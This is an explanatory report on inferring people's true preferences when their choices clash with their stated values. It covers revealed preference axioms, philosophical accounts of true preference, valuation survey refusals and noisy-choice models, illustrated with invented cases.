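# Inferring a person's true preferences from choices that conflict with their stated values

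## Choices, statements and preferences

Inferring a person's preferences means working out, from what they say and do, which outcomes they rank above others. Economists do this to predict demand and judge policies, psychologists to study decisions, and some machine-learning researchers to help software learn what people value. The inference is usually uncontroversial when a person's words and choices agree, but it is harder when they say they want one thing and choose another, or when their choices conflict with each other.

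This invented example contains both conflicts. Ana works for a firm with one office in an inland city and another on the coast. She lives inland but says she would rather live by the sea. The firm offers her a transfer to the coastal office at equal pay, and she refuses. Later the firm moves her to the coast anyway. It then offers to move her back inland, again at equal pay, and she refuses that too.

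An observer who relies on Ana's words will conclude that she prefers the sea. Her first refusal suggests that she prefers the inland city, and her second suggests that she prefers the sea.

### The basic terms

An option is something a person can do or have, described fully enough that taking it rules out the alternatives. The options a person has at one time make up a choice set, or menu. When the firm first offered Ana the transfer, her menu had two options, moving to the coast and staying inland. She chose to stay inland by refusing the transfer.

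It can be hard to describe the options a person is choosing between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Which of them a person prefers depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture, so she is ranking the results she can get from the goods rather than the goods themselves. Similarly, the option Ana turned down combined the sea with, perhaps, a new flat and a long journey to see her old friends.

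A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, unlike a claim that one option is simply better. "Ana likes the sea" does not state a preference, because it leaves out what she likes the sea more than. Philosophers distinguish partial preferences, which concern one aspect of the options, from total preferences, which take everything into account. If Ana's remark was only about surroundings, she could sincerely prefer the coast in that respect and the inland city overall, and her words would not conflict with her first refusal. An observer should rule out this possibility before considering more unusual explanations.

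Economists usually require two more things of a person's preferences. Completeness means that for any two options, the person ranks one above the other or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. The standard argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. Starting with A, she pays a dealer to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that each swap remains worth paying for, however much she has already paid, which a critic can deny.

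Utility is a number assigned to an option so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. Ordinal utility represents only this ranking. If Ana prefers the sea to the inland city, an economist can assign them 2 and 1, or 200 and 1, and both assignments describe the same ranking. Measuring how much she prefers one option to another takes more evidence, usually from choices among lotteries. Suppose Ana ranks the sea first, the inland city second and a posting abroad last, and an economist assigns the sea a utility of 1 and the posting abroad a utility of 0. If she finds the inland city exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the sea and a 30 per cent chance of the posting abroad, then the inland city has a utility of 0.7. This calculation assumes that she values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

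A stated preference is the ranking a person reports in a survey or in conversation. A revealed preference is the ranking that would explain a person's observed choices if she chose what she ranked highest. The observer sees the choices but only assumes that she chose this way, and the inference depends on that assumption.

### Samuelson's proposal

Nineteenth-century economists mostly thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed that its unit was the smallest increase in pleasure a person could perceive, but this left open how to measure it. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) traces the reaction to this view. In 1892 Irving Fisher suggested that economists study decisions instead of sensations. In his approach, if someone chooses one bundle of goods over another, the first has greater utility for that person, and psychologists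 can determine whether the motive was pleasure, duty or fear.

The American economist Paul Samuelson thought that talk of utility had become circular. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled that economists said people acted to maximise their utility. When asked what utility was, they replied that people would not have acted as they did unless doing so maximised their satisfaction. Without the redundant term, this explanation reduces to "people do what they do", though Samuelson admitted to exaggerating a little.

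Samuelson's 1938 paper on consumer behaviour took the criticism further than his contemporaries had. They had already given up measuring pleasure and worked with indifference curves, which join the bundles of goods a person likes equally. Samuelson argued that if economists cannot learn how utility behaves through introspection, many people would say they cannot learn the slope of an indifference curve that way either. He proposed to "start anew" and build the theory of demand on choices alone.

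In revealed preference theory, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. It takes at least two purchases to produce a contradiction, and the theory is not circular because such contradictions are possible. Samuelson remembered the idea coming to him while he was arguing with one of his teachers about the shape of indifference curves. He saw that two observed combinations of prices and quantities could be enough to refute the claim that a consumer was maximising anything.

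Here is such a refutation, with made-up numbers. In the first week, tea costs 1 a packet and coffee costs 2, and a shopper buys 2 packets of tea and 4 of coffee. In the second week, tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1, and she buys 4 packets of tea and 2 of coffee. She spends 10 each week, though she could have bought the other week's basket for 8. No single ranking in which more is better can explain both choices.

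She broke the weak axiom of revealed preference. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states that if a person's choices reveal a preference for X over Y on one occasion, they should not reveal a preference for Y over X on another. The version for menus needs no prices. If a person picks X from a menu that also contains Y, she must never pick Y and reject X from any menu containing both.

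### Two menus, and Ana again

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a violation caused by ordinary politeness. Erna, a dinner guest, sees one last apple in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. Had the basket held an apple and an orange, she would have taken the apple. This breaks the axiom because she chooses nothing over the apple when those are her only options, but chooses the apple when an orange is added, even though she could still take nothing.

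In a second example, the options themselves give the chooser information. A man visiting a friend can stay for tea or go home, and he stays. On his next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and he leaves because the offer of cocaine has changed his idea of what staying for tea would involve.

A polite guest who refuses the last apple but takes one when an orange would be left over doesn't seem confused, and neither does a guest who declines tea only when the host has cocaine out. An economist who wants to keep the axiom these choices violate can say that the options were badly described, and that each guest was offered different things in the two situations. This is often the right reply. But an observer who may split an option in two whenever choices clash will never find a violation, and is only saying that people do what they do. To test the axiom, the observer must decide beforehand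 which differences between situations count.

Ana's two refusals raise this problem. If we describe her options as living inland and living by the sea, both offers gave her the same menu, and she chose inland once and the sea once. If each refusal shows a strict preference, she has broken the weak axiom. But she may find the two places equally good, in which case either choice is consistent with her ranking. Her tastes may also have changed once she knew the coast. Or the description may leave out something she cares about. The obvious candidate is a preference for the status quo, since both times she stayed where she was already living. We cannot tell from her choices alone which explanation is right.

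Choices can also pass the test without fitting any transitive ranking, because the weak axiom rules out direct reversals between two options but not longer loops. Someone who picks A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from A and C, for example, has never reversed herself. Moscati describes a study published in 1954 in which the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The three candidates differed in intelligence, beauty and wealth, and each beat one rival on two of the three. Seventeen students made choices that formed a loop. May's explanation was that they chose the candidate who was better on two of the three criteria each time, which made their overall ranking intransitive even though the ranking on each criterion was transitive.

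Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 closes the gap by forbidding loops of any length. In 1967 Sydney Afriat addressed the case researchers actually face, in which they have a limited list of purchases and don't know what the shopper would do at other prices. Afriat showed that some utility function fits such a list exactly when the list satisfies a slightly relaxed form of Houthakker's condition. Da Silva and Bonini (2026) point out in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* that even then, the data may fit several rankings and leave open which one the person has. Samuelson was already cautious about this in 1948, writing that a consumer's market behaviour reveals a preference pattern "if there is such a consistent pattern".

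### Why economists came to trust choices, and why researchers still ask

Economists' preference for evidence from choices over statements hardened in a dispute about an experiment by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In 1930 he tried to draw a real person's indifference curves. He presented a woman with a starting bundle, such as 8 hats and 8 pairs of shoes, and then with more than 200 other combinations in random order, and asked her which she preferred. The choices were hypothetical, and she never received any of the goods. Moscati records how economists responded. When Thurstone presented the work to them in 1932, Mordecai Ezekiel objected that people's answers to questions differ from their behaviour. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen dismissed the experiment in a footnote as irrelevant to a theory of actual choice. In 1942 W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman set the standard that an experiment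 must record "actual reactions to actual stimuli".

This criticism is reasonable. Ana can say she would love to live by the sea without having to move, while the transfer would have obliged her to go. But the critics were objecting to the method, and in Moscati's account none of them showed that Thurstone's subject would have bought different hats in a shop. Their own standard was also very hard to meet. Wallis and Friedman imagined offering a child combinations of candy and ice cream that the child then had to eat. The experimenter would need to repeat the same offers day after day to get one usable observation, and the child's tastes would change before there were enough observations. Stephen Rousseas and Albert Hart tried to answer the criticism in 1951 by having students rank plates of scrambled eggs and bacon. They wrote that each student had to eat what he chose, but Moscati, who examined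 the paper, doubts that any of the students did.

Most economists never accepted the radical part of Samuelson's programme, the claim that preferences are nothing more than choices, but they kept the tests and a strong habit of looking at behaviour first. In *Surveys for Economic Research*, the economist Stefanie Stantcheva calls revealed preference "our holy grail" but explains that she still runs surveys because people's everyday behaviour often does not show their beliefs and attitudes on important issues. A researcher could try to recover these from behaviour with a full mathematical model, but Stantcheva (2025) says in *A primer on Survey and Experimental Methods for Public Economics* that this requires many assumptions to make up for variation missing from the data.

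The most serious problem with inferring preferences from choices is that people choose based on what they expect to happen as well as what they want. If Ana turned down the transfer because she had heard that the coastal office was about to close, her refusal is very little evidence of how she feels about the sea, and the quickest way to find out is to ask her. People also have preferences that no choice could express. They care which lottery ticket wins, but nobody gets to pick the winner. A government that wants to know how much people value a remote wetland they will never visit has no purchases to examine.

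The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret a person's answers about her preferences. An answer can be treated as verbal behaviour, to be explained like any other choice, or as a report by someone with privileged access to her own mind. An observer who takes the second view will give Ana's remark about the sea more weight, though privileged access does not guarantee a truthful report.

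### How words and deeds come apart

In this report, a person's true preference is the ranking that an observer tries to recover after setting aside pretence, error and habit. This is a working definition, and philosophers and economists disagree about what such a ranking would consist in and whether people always have one.

A person's statements and choices can conflict even when the observer has described the options properly and knows what the person believed about them. The person may be insincere, saying or doing something for effect, as Ana might if she praised the sea only to please a manager from the coast. The person may also be undecided. If Ana has not settled on a ranking, her remark and her refusals each reflect whatever mattered to her that day. Finally, the person may show weakness of will by acting against her own judgement of what is best, as Ana would if she concluded that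 she ought to take the transfer and then turned it down.

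## What a "true preference" could be

Ruth, another invented person, smokes every day, wishes she could quit and regrets each cigarette. She knows what smoking does to her lungs, nobody makes her smoke, and her regret is sincere. Two observers can agree on all of this and still disagree about what Ruth prefers, because they mean different things by "preference". Economists, philosophers and psychologists have defended five main accounts of what a preference is.

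### A pattern of choices

Some economists hold that a preference is only a convenient description of choices. On this view, preferring one outcome to another means that you choose it, or would choose it, when both are available (Thoma, *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, 2021). *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2008) is a well-known defence of the view. It argues that economists build their models to explain choices, so evidence about brains or feelings can neither confirm nor refute those models.

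Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects the claim but points out that it concerns only "preference" as a technical term in economics. An economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind.

Thoma defends the view that preferences are patterns of choice by pointing to the many ways people choose. They act from habit, after long thought, on impulse or out of obligation, and psychologists disagree about the details. On this view, one theory covers all these cases, and also the rats and pigeons whose behaviour economists have studied.

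On this account, Ruth prefers smoking to not smoking. Her wish and her regret are facts about her, but only her choices count towards her preference. If she buys nicotine patches, or leaves her cigarettes at home on Mondays, the observer has to fit those choices into the same ranking, perhaps by saying that she prefers smoking when a packet is within reach but prefers mornings without a packet nearby. As Samuelson intended, this leaves open whether smoking is good for her. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) quotes Samuelson's warning that nothing in his 1938 paper bears on welfare, except by exposing how economists had confused welfare with the paper's own subject.

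Critics object that this account leaves out beliefs. In an example Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must describe options in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs, including any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the choice. On that description, Sam chose what seemed to be avocado, and the preference is still a pattern of choices. Beck thinks this concedes too much. A feature changes a person's choice because the person cares about it, Beck argues, so the economist is still using information about motives. That conclusion seems a little hasty, since an observer can find out which features matter by varying them and watching what the person does, without a theory of why they matter.

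A harder problem is that if Ruth's preference for smoking is her pattern of smoking, it can't explain why she smokes. In a reply to Gul and Pesendorfer, the economist Schipper adds that even standard economics has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

### A state of mind

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks economists' practice commits them to treating preferences as more than patterns in choices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) quotes his definition, in which Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks is relevant to their value. He takes this ranking to be a state of mind that, together with her beliefs, causes her choices. Franz Dietrich and Christian List hold a less demanding view, in which a preference is whatever state in the person plays the right role in causing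 her choices, however her brain produces it.

Thoma doubts that people have the states this requires. Suppose someone drinks coffee on ordinary days for the taste, but tea on the day of an important meeting to stay calm. A single consistent ranking covers both choices only if the options it ranks include the circumstances, such as coffee on a day without a meeting. But on an ordinary morning she just wants coffee and forms no attitude about meetings. Beck replies that the state need not be conscious. Whatever would make her choose tea on the day of an important meeting is part of her preference even on days without one. An observer who saw only ordinary mornings might conclude that she always ranks coffee above tea. That conclusion would fit every observed choice but still be wrong about her preference.

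Whether Ruth prefers to smoke on this account depends on how closely it ties preference to action. Economists want preferences to determine choices, given a person's beliefs and constraints, and Beck notes that Hausman's definition leaves no room for choosing against one's preference. So if Ruth knows she could leave the cigarette alone and smokes it, she ranks smoking higher at that moment. Hausman also thinks that preferences can be mistaken, and he lists weakness of will and addiction among the flaws that make them poor guides to a person's welfare. Ruth prefers to smoke, then, but her doctor shouldn't take this as evidence of what is good for her. In ordinary speech we might say that she prefers to quit but fails to act on that preference, which means giving up the rule that preferences determine choices.

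### Choosing against one's own interest

Even a consistent, well-informed person may knowingly choose what is worse for her, as Amartya Sen argued in "Rational Fools" (1977). He distinguished sympathy from commitment. If another person's suffering upsets you and you help, you act from sympathy, and helping also makes you feel better. If the suffering leaves you no worse off but you think it wrong and act to stop it, you act from commitment, which may mean passing over the option that is best for you.

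Suppose Ruth promised her father never to smoke in his house. After his death she inherits it, and she still goes out into the rain to smoke, though nobody would know if she smoked inside. Her choice doesn't show that she is better off in the rain. Hausman would include the promise in her preference ranking, because the ranking covers everything she takes to matter. Sen objected to using one ranking for everything, because it hides the difference between what benefits a person and what she thinks she ought to do. Neither would infer Ruth's interests directly from her choices.

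### What a person would choose without errors

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. Behavioural economists took up a similar idea, and some call the corrected preferences "normative preferences". Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They want to make people better off by those people's own standards.

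Ruth has the information already. With complete self-control she would presumably quit, so this account concludes that she truly prefers quitting.

Some corrections of this kind are uncontroversial. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake if it chooses the more expensive of two tariffs for an identical energy supply. Other cases are harder. They describe an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. Other students chose between a mug and the same sums of money. The median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers, though both groups could leave with either a mug or the money. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show which valuation is mistaken.

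Infante and colleagues argue that the error-free account depends on an imaginary reasoner inside each person. Their example is Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit has the more prominent place on a cafeteria counter. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A manager who wants to arrange the counter for Joe's benefit needs a ranking of cake and fruit that stays the same however she arranges it. Otherwise the ranking can't tell her where to put the cake.
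2. The ranking has to express Joe's own judgement. If the manager were using an objective measure, such as his health, she would have no reason to ask what he would choose without errors.
3. Prices come in an order, but a person's judgements may not. If removing Joe's errors would leave a complete and stable ranking, he must have some capacity for reasoning that can produce one. This capacity is the "inner rational agent".
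4. Psychology gives no evidence of such a capacity. Psychologists can explain Joe's choices by what he pays attention to, and it adds nothing to call one distribution of attention correct and the others errors.
5. Even faultless reasoning may fail to rank the two options.

They conclude that there is no general reason to expect a stable preference behind choices like Joe's.

To support the claim about faultless reasoning, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact, but the same feelings as Joe. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. If this knowledge doesn't settle which is better overall, he still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking it. Any fixed ranking he forced himself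 to adopt would be arbitrary, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along.

### Replies to the objection

Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, and someone defending the idea of an inner agent might identify that agent with slow thinking. Infante and colleagues answer that reflective thinking evolved later and seems mostly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. We can't assume that it could produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself. They accept that a two-system model may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit.

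Hausman denied that his account needs an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we have ordinary evidence that health matters more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought only enough money to the cafeteria for fruit, he would have regretted that while eating it. Asking Joe which of these moments represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on when we ask.

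A defender can also define true preferences by coherence, without assuming an inner reasoner. Joe's true preferences would be those he would have after the smallest change that made his attitudes consistent. This definition requires no special mental process, but there may be several equally small changes that would work. Ruth's attitudes would be consistent if she gave up either her intention to smoke or her intention to quit. To choose between these changes, the observer needs a further view about what is good for her.

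The most modest reply is to keep the calculations without claiming that they describe the person's mind. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a method for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. The doctor fits a model that allows for distorted probabilities and extra weight on losses, then removes both effects. Infante and colleagues do not object to this as a way to make inconsistent answers usable, provided nobody claims that the resulting ranking was in the patient's mind.

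The objection applies to Ruth only if her judgement changes with her craving. If she thinks she ought not to smoke even as she lights up, her judgement stays the same, and the observer can find it without assuming a hidden reasoner. But if she sincerely thinks the cigarette is worth it until she has put it out, she is in the same position as Joe.

### What a person endorses

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked among a person's actual attitudes for the ones that represent what she really wants. In a 1971 paper on free will, he distinguished first-order desires, such as Ruth's desire for a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. Ruth has a second-order desire if she wishes her craving would stop moving her to smoke. Frankfurt contrasted an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but wishes that desire would not move him to take it, with a willing addict, who is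 content to act on the desire. Ruth resembles the unwilling addict, so on this account her true preference is to quit.

But a second-order desire is still a desire and may have no special authority. Ruth might wish to be rid of her craving only because her colleagues disapprove of smokers. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches tries to base that authority on values. A person has a value commitment if she cares about something, believes she has good reasons to care, and keeps caring across situations and on reflection. Her values-based preferences are the ones she expresses when she follows a plan that fits the commitment.

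DesRoches applies this to Joe, who is now committed to his health. A myopic Joe plans to eat fruit but takes the cake when he sees it. A sophisticated Joe foresees the temptation and drinks a litre of water beforehand to dull his craving. A resolute Joe makes a plan and keeps to it. The sophisticated and the resolute Joe both eat fruit, but the resolute Joe avoids the discomfort of drinking the water, so DesRoches recommends resolve. This recommendation assumes that Joe can keep to a plan by deciding to, which Ruth seems unable to do.

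The account allows lapses. Joe may choose cake once in a hundred meals and still follow a healthy plan, or he may reconsider and give up the commitment. He may also give in to an unusually strong temptation if he would be willing to give in to every temptation of that strength.

Suppose Ruth will have a hundred cravings for a cigarette. During each one she wants to smoke that one cigarette and refuse the rest, but she would always rather refuse all hundred than smoke all hundred, even during a craving. If she gives in every time, she gets the outcome she likes less. By her own standards, then, smoking is a mistake unless a craving is so strong that she would accept giving in to every craving like it.

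DesRoches answers the inner-agent objection by saying that value commitments are psychologically real and stable. This is true by definition of anyone who has such a commitment, but it leaves open whether Ruth has one. DesRoches also accepts that many choices involve no such commitment; a person need not have a settled view about coffee mugs, for example.

### No preference until someone asks

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence that people often work out a preference only when they have to give one. In experiments first published in 1971, they offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the bet they were more likely to win but put a higher price on the bet with the larger win. Infante and colleagues point out that neither choosing nor pricing is an obviously biased way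 to elicit a preference. The two tasks seem to use different mental processes, and we have no independent way to tell which one, if either, gives the true ranking.

People can also build a preference by thinking. The statistician Leonard Savage did so with a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Savage described its four gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
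|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes. If he ignores those tickets, both decisions are between a certain $500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the certain sum, so he switched to Gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they deny that it uncovered the one right answer. Savage asked himself a new question, trusted his answer to it and made his other answers consistent with it.

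This also happens when people know the options well. Infante and colleagues also describe a field experiment in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a familiar snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier.

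Ruth's ranking might similarly change, with quitting first after a cigarette and smoking first before the next one. On this account, she may have no settled ranking behind either answer. Her years of regret are weaker evidence of a settled ranking than they seem, because the regret always comes just after she has smoked. An observer would learn more from what she says during a craving.

### What an observer should look for

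If preferences are patterns of choice, an observer needs to see more of Ruth's choices in varied conditions, including any choices that limit what she can do later. If preferences are states of mind, the observer also needs to know what she believes, and can use what she says and her regret as evidence.

If a true preference is what Ruth would choose without errors, the observer should look at what she chooses when she is rested, informed and free of craving. The observer also has to say beforehand which conditions count as causes of error, and defend that list, since a different list could give a different answer.

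If endorsement is what matters, the evidence is whether Ruth treats her wish to quit as a reason to act, plans around it and still holds it during a craving. Edelman suggests asking people how they came to consider the options they chose from. In Edelman's example, Janet takes a miserable job to feed her children. The choice expresses her values if she was looking for ways to take responsibility for her family, but it mostly reflects her situation if she was desperate for any job. In the second case, Edelman would ask whether she wishes her situation had been different. Ruth could similarly say whether she wishes there were no shop selling cigarettes in her office lobby.

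An observer who suspects that Ruth has no settled preference should ask her in several ways and at several times. If her answers depend on how or when she is asked, the observer should report that variation instead of choosing one answer as the true one.

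## What a single acceptance or refusal shows

Nadia, a third invented person, owns a ticket to a concert. A stranger offers her $200 for it and she refuses. An observer might conclude that she would rather have the ticket than $200. This sounds like a plain description of what happened, but it rests on several assumptions:

1. Nadia knew about the offer.
2. She understood it.
3. She believed the buyer would pay.
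4. She did not expect a better offer later.
5. She cared only about the outcome, meaning whether she ended up with the ticket or the money.

As with any revealed preference, the observer also assumes that she chose what she ranked higher.

### Turning offers into bounds

If the assumptions hold, the refusal means that the ticket is worth at least $200 to Nadia. If a second buyer then offers $300 and she accepts, the ticket's value to her lies between $200 and $300, provided it did not change between the two offers. Here "value" means the smallest sum she would accept for the ticket. She might not pay that much to buy it, since people can become attached to what they already own.

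Researchers use the same method to value things that nobody sells. They ask a person whether she would pay a certain price, then repeat the question with a higher or lower one. In *A contingent valuation experiment about future particle accelerators at CERN*, 38 per cent of people asked about €3 first agreed to both that price and a higher one, compared with 9 per cent of those asked about €50 first. So the respondents as a group paid attention to the price, but any one of them may still have misunderstood the question.

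### When the assumptions fail

Suppose the ticket is really worth only $120 to Nadia. She could still refuse $200 for any of these reasons:

- The message went to her spam folder. The buyer's records show an offer and no sale, which looks the same as a refusal.
- She has two tickets, and the buyer meant $200 for each. She thought he meant $200 for the pair, so she turned down what she took to be $100 a ticket.
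- She thinks there is an even chance that the buyer will take the ticket and never pay. If she values a gamble at its average, the offer is worth only $100 to her.
- She expects someone to offer $260 tomorrow. Ana might have refused her transfer to the coast for a similar reason, if she thought the firm would soon add a pay rise.

In each case the observer's lower bound of $200 is wrong. The upper bound is more reliable. If Nadia accepts $300 despite doubting that the buyer will pay, the ticket must be worth less than $300 to her. If she accepts it despite expecting better offers, the ticket is still worth at most $300 to her. A misunderstanding can make either bound wrong, because she may accept a deal she thinks is more generous than it is.

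The upper bound also fails if Nadia cares about more than the ticket and the money. She might value the ticket at $400 and sell it to a friend for $300 as a favour. Or she might refuse every offer because she thinks it's wrong to resell tickets, in which case her refusals show nothing about how much she wants to hear the band. She might even refuse because she wants to impress other fans.

False beliefs often complicate this kind of inference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who study how software can learn what people value, list them among the reasons people's choices depart from what would serve them best.

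Even when all the assumptions hold, an acceptance only shows how a person ranks the options they had. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, retells Tom Slee's example of two friends walking in remote country. One falls down a well, and the other offers to throw her a rope for $1,000,000. She accepts, which shows that she would rather pay than die, but she would prefer a free rope.

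### Refusals that are not valuations

When a survey asks what people would pay for a public good, such as a healthy lake, a respondent may offer nothing because the lake is worth nothing to her or because she objects to being asked. Economists call the second kind of refusal a protest answer.

Protest answers can outnumber genuine refusals. In the European survey in *Willingness to pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases*, 14.8 per cent of respondents would pay nothing. Of these, 57.3 per cent said that such a system was the government's task, while 17.2 per cent said it was not worth it. *Economic benefits of aquatic invasive species management in freshwater systems* reports 16.4 per cent protest refusals and 8.0 per cent genuine ones among general residents. In *Valuing an urban marathon as a public sport service*, a survey about the Seoul marathon, 421 of 1,250 people would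 pay nothing. The researchers counted 180 of them as protesters for objecting to paying through taxes or distrusting the local government.

Researchers usually identify protesters by asking people why they refused, so they rely on what people say to interpret a refusal. They tend to leave protesters out of the average. This is sensible if protesters value the good about as much as everyone else does, but in the disease survey they were older and poorer than the other respondents and knew less about outbreaks. The survey's researchers also counted people who couldn't pay as genuine zeros, although someone with no money to spare may still want the system very much. An acceptance can also mislead if someone agrees to a price only to show support for a good cause.

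### Offers that change what a person knows

An offer can also change what the chooser believes about the thing she owns. Suppose Nadia has agreed to sell her ticket for $300, but the buyer drops out. Someone else then offers $600. She wonders why anyone would pay so much, guesses that this will be the band's last concert, and keeps the ticket. According to the method of bounds, the ticket is worth at most $300 and at least $600, which is impossible. But neither choice was a mistake, because the second offer gave her reason to think the ticket was better than she had realised. The guest who left when his friend offered cocaine also learned something from the offer.

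Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Nadia's case supports this. An economist could remove the contradiction by redescribing her options, as with the two guests, but would first have to know what she inferred from the offer, which her two choices do not show.

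### Allowing for noise

People also make careless choices, and they respond to small considerations that an observer can't see. Economists and psychologists often allow for this by assuming that a better offer makes acceptance more likely but never certain:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(u_new − u_old)))

Here u_new is the utility of the option on offer, u_old is the utility of what the person already has, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Choice precision, θ, measures how reliably the person picks the option she values more. If she values the two options equally, she accepts half the time, whatever θ is.

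Suppose the ticket is worth $250 to Nadia, and we measure utility in hundreds of dollars. An offer of $300 is then better than the ticket by 0.5, and an offer of $200 is worse by 0.5. Her chances of accepting are:

| Choice precision | Offer of $200 | Offer of $250 | Offer of $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| θ = 2 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| θ = 10 | 1% | 50% | 99% |

At θ = 0 she chooses at random, so her answers carry no information. At θ = 10 she behaves almost exactly as the method of bounds assumes.

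When choices are noisy, a refusal makes some values more likely without ruling out the others. Say an observer thinks the ticket is equally likely to be worth $150 or $250 to Nadia, and that θ is 2. Nadia would refuse $200 with probability 0.73 if the ticket were worth $250 to her, and 0.27 if it were worth $150. After one refusal, the observer should be 73 per cent confident that it is worth $250. A second refusal raises this to 88 per cent, if Nadia considers the offer afresh instead of repeating her earlier answer.

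The observer had to assume a value for θ because it can't be inferred from a single refusal. Nadia may have refused because she cares a lot about the ticket and chooses carelessly, or cares a little and chooses carefully. Making her many offers at different prices would show which explanation is right. The price she accepts half the time is the ticket's value to her, and θ is higher the more steeply her acceptance rate rises around that price.

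### How people read each other's choices

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested whether ordinary people reason in roughly this way in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. The researchers used a version of the formula for any number of options to work backwards from choices to likely preferences. In the first experiment, 85 students each received cards showing 47 choices. On some students' cards, a person had taken one of several bags of candy, and these students ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked candy X.

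Taking candy X alone over four other single candies was the strongest evidence of liking X. Taking a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with one candy was weak evidence, since almost anyone would want the larger bag. The students' average ranking of the choices correlated with the model's at 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order. Other students ranked choices between sets of electric shocks by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X, and their average ranking correlated with the model's at 0.90.

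The second experiment, with 160 people online, included a case that earlier theories could not settle. Lee takes a bag with X and another candy, and turns down two bags with two candies each. Rachel takes X alone and turns down two single candies. Lee gives up more candy, which suggests he likes X more, but he may have wanted the other candy in his bag. The model inferred a slightly stronger preference for X in Rachel, and so did the participants.

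In the third experiment, 30 people compared choices that would be equally informative if everyone always took what they valued most. For example, someone who picks X over another candy several times would then reveal no more than someone who does it once. Participants thought the repeated choice was better evidence, as it should be if choices are noisy. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, had already found that a similar model could explain how young children infer preferences.

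The choosers in Jern and colleagues' experiments were hypothetical, so they had no real tastes to check the participants' answers against. The experiments are good evidence about how people make these inferences, but they don't measure how often people are right. The model also fit less closely for the shocks, where a rule based on just one feature of the choice described 21 of 39 participants better.

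The formula can mislead when options are nearly identical. Suppose a commuter drives to work when she could have taken a red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise the same and she still drives, the formula yields a stronger preference for driving, even though she has rejected no new kind of option.

### Choosing one option and rejecting the other

When a person must take one of two options, choosing the first should be the same as rejecting the second, and the formula treats it that way. The share of people who choose an option and the share who reject it should therefore add up to 100 per cent, however noisy the choices are.

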